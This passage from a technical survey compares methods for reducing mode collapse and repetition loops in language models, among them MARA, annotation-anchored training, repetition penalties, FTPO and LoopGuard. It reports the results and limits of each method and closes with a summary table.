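$$r_{\text{new}}(y) = r(y_{\text{anchor}}) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{anchor}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

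Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a reward of 1, and a wrong answer has a reward of 0. Ordinary tuning keeps the correct answers at about 62.5% and 37.5%. With a β of 0.05, MARA raises the less likely correct answer's reward to about 1.026, and the ideal model then gives each correct answer 50%. The wrong answer gets no bonus and has almost no probability. If a prompt has no good answers, the model stays close to the reference.

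GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with MARA without any loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, someone still has to set the threshold for what counts as good, and MARA deliberately ignores differences in quality above it. MARA also aims to make every good text equally likely, rather than every good idea. If one joke has a hundred good wordings and another has only one, the ideal model would tell the first joke a hundred times as often. Since tuned models already vary their wording more than their content, this could matter a lot for stories and jokes.

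### Keeping the base model's range of ideas

Annotation-anchored training is meant to preserve variety in ideas. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* treats an answer as the result of choosing what to write about and how to write it. Fine-tuning should improve how a model writes, but it normally also narrows what the model writes about.

The method separates them with short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad":

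1. Before pretraining, another language model tags each passage with its topic, setting, people and so on. The new model learns to predict these tags and then the passage.
2. During SFT, each example consists of a prompt, the answer's tags and the answer. The training penalty counts only the answer, so the model learns to follow the tags but gets almost no training in which tags to choose.
3. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, choosing them much as it did after pretraining, and then writes a story to match.

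The researchers trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters this way. They measured variety as the average entropy of eight story features, including setting, genre and the main character's name.

| 2.5-billion-parameter model | Entropy of stories |
|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 8.30 |
| The same model without writing tags first | 7.01 |

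Ordinary SFT lost 1.68, and the new method lost 0.26. The last row shows that the model must write the tags to benefit. Tagging only the SFT examples didn't work well either, because the model had never learned a wide range of tags in pretraining.

A separate experiment supports the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the output closely followed the variety in the training set, but it did so much less with the tags.

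The models lost little ability. They averaged 62.3% on nine standard tests with the method and 62.4% with ordinary SFT, and a judge model rated the stories as better at a given level of variety. But a developer has to tag the pretraining data, so the method can't repair a finished model. The models were also small, and their training stopped at SFT. Preference tuning could still make one kind of story much more likely than the others, and the experiment didn't test whether the tags would prevent that.

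### Temperature and repetition penalties against loops

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to reduce loops, and it does this better than it increases variety. But Pipis and colleagues' graph task showed that a model that loops less can still take far longer than necessary, because it hasn't learned the missing step.

A repetition penalty directly lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A model gives each token a raw score before computing probabilities, and a token that scores 1 point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The usual penalty divides the score of any token that has already appeared by a fixed number, or multiplies it if the score is negative. Suppose a token that has already appeared scores 10 and a new one scores 8.

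| Penalty | Score of the repeated token | Its odds against the new token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1.15 | 8.7 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.30 | 7.7 | 0.7 to 1 |

At 1.30, the penalty makes the new token more likely than the repeated one, even when the text needs the repetition. Code needs a lot of repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues applied this penalty to a small Gemma 4 model, E4B, and asked it for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the answer ran to the length limit while its syntax broke down. In one, the model used the command `writeln!` several times and then switched to `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The penalty thus caused the runaway output that people use it to prevent. It also damaged ordinary sentences, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

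A repetition penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases and helped the larger models finish long factual lists. It didn't eliminate doom looping, because a model's output can repeat doubts about the same fact in new words. Code was fine at 1.15, and the largest Gemma 4 model's code was fine even at 1.30, but the test used only one programming prompt, so the safe range for other tasks is unclear.

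### Training and editing a model to loop less

Unlikelihood training makes repetition less likely in the model itself. To the usual cross-entropy, the 2019 paper *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* adds a penalty for giving a high probability to tokens that appeared earlier but don't come next. For each of these tokens, the penalty is

$$-\log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. A probability of 0.1 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3. If the real text repeats a word, the extra penalty doesn't apply to it, so the model can still learn useful repetition. In a further stage, the model writes its own continuations, and training penalizes the tokens in any string that it repeats. The paper reports less repetition under greedy decoding and beam search, while the model predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

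Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the method behind Liquid AI's preference training against loops, trains the model to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop starts. Lazaridis and colleagues compared FTPO with their own neuron-editing method on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 new prompts.

| | Answers that looped | Answers that ended by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 181 | 95 |
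| After editing 100 neurons | 104 | 166 |
| After FTPO | 0 | 189 |

FTPO removed every detected loop, but more than half the answers still ran to the length limit, so a loop count of zero doesn't mean that the model reliably finishes its answers. Of the 181 answers that had looped before, only 68 now ended by themselves.

These figures come from a version that the researchers stopped training early, which preserved the model's scores on seven ability tests. When they trained it for longer, some loops came back and six of the seven scores dropped sharply. The same procedure produced only about 2,000 training pairs for the Gemma model E4B, a tenth as many as for Qwen, and E4B's loops didn't decrease.

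Editing neurons requires no training, but the Qwen edit introduced 34 new loops while it stopped 111.

### Changing what the model attends to

Once a loop has started, a program can also remove the text that sustains it. LoopGuard, from Xu and colleagues, monitors the most recent tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of tokens that the model predicted with near certainty. It removes text only when enough of these signs occur together and the output has also stopped adding anything new or begun to repeat its ending. These conditions protect tables and choruses, which may briefly show one sign.

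LoopGuard then deletes much of the KV cache, the stored results that attention draws on. It keeps the beginning (which contains the instructions), a thin sample of the older text, and some recent text without the repeated part. If the loop returns soon afterwards, it keeps even less of the recent text. It waits between interventions to give the model time to recover.

Xu and colleagues reduced loop rates to below 3% on prompts that had made nearly every answer loop under greedy decoding. An ordinary assistant that loops in 2% of its answers has much less room to improve. Their test also counted an answer as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, so it would miss an answer that repeated itself for a while and then stopped. Deleting context is risky because a model partway through a long list may lose access to the items it has already given.

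*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* also intervenes in the stored attention states, but instead of deleting a stretch of text, it weakens the patterns that confine the model's internal activity to a small region. In principle, this could counter a gradual narrowing before exact repetition begins.

### Why a remedy for one failure may not help with the other

A repetition penalty can't keep one sample from repeating another, because it depends only on the text in the current run. If two people ask for a joke in separate conversations, the penalty applies the same rule in both runs, so if the atoms joke is still the most likely one after the penalty, both people will probably get it. Putting the first joke into the second prompt would make the penalty discourage the joke's words, but not its idea. For example, a model that has just compared time to a river might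 then compare it to a stream.

A set of answers can score high on variety even if every answer loops. If ten answers each get stuck repeating a different sentence, their embeddings may be far apart. Any method that makes the beginnings of answers differ could produce this result, because each answer can still loop later.

Asking for a long list might even increase the risk of loops. A request for every possible answer resembles the long factual lists that made Gemma 4 loop, especially once the model starts to run out of answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided very long lists because quality fell, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues report how often the lists looped.

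The table shows which failure the evidence for each remedy covers. Only temperature and cutoff rules have been tested on both failures, and those tests come from separate studies.

| Remedy | Variety across samples | Loops | Tests on both? | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Small gain before nonsense | Fewer | Yes | Answers can stay long |
| Cutoff rules such as top-p | Little or no gain | Far fewer than greedy decoding | Yes | Discard some good tokens |
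| Asking for a list, with or without probabilities | Large gain within the list | No test | No | Later answers are worse |
| Choosing a model for each request | Modest gain | No test | No | Needs many models |
| Diverse preference optimization | Gain | No test | No | Depends on the minimum score |
| Soft preference learning | Gain | No test | No | Bad answers become likelier too |
| MARA | Gain | No test | No | Ignores differences among good answers |
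| Annotation-anchored training | Most of the SFT loss avoided | No test | No | Needs tags in pretraining |
| Repetition penalty | No test | Fewer | No | Can break code and set phrases |
| Unlikelihood training | No test | Fewer | No | Needs further training |
| FTPO | No test | None left in the best case | No | Many answers still don't end |
| Editing neurons | No test | Fewer | No | Can cause new loops |
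| LoopGuard | No test | Far fewer on prompts built to loop | No | Deletes context |
| Geometric regulation | No test | Fewer | No | Needs access to the model's internals |
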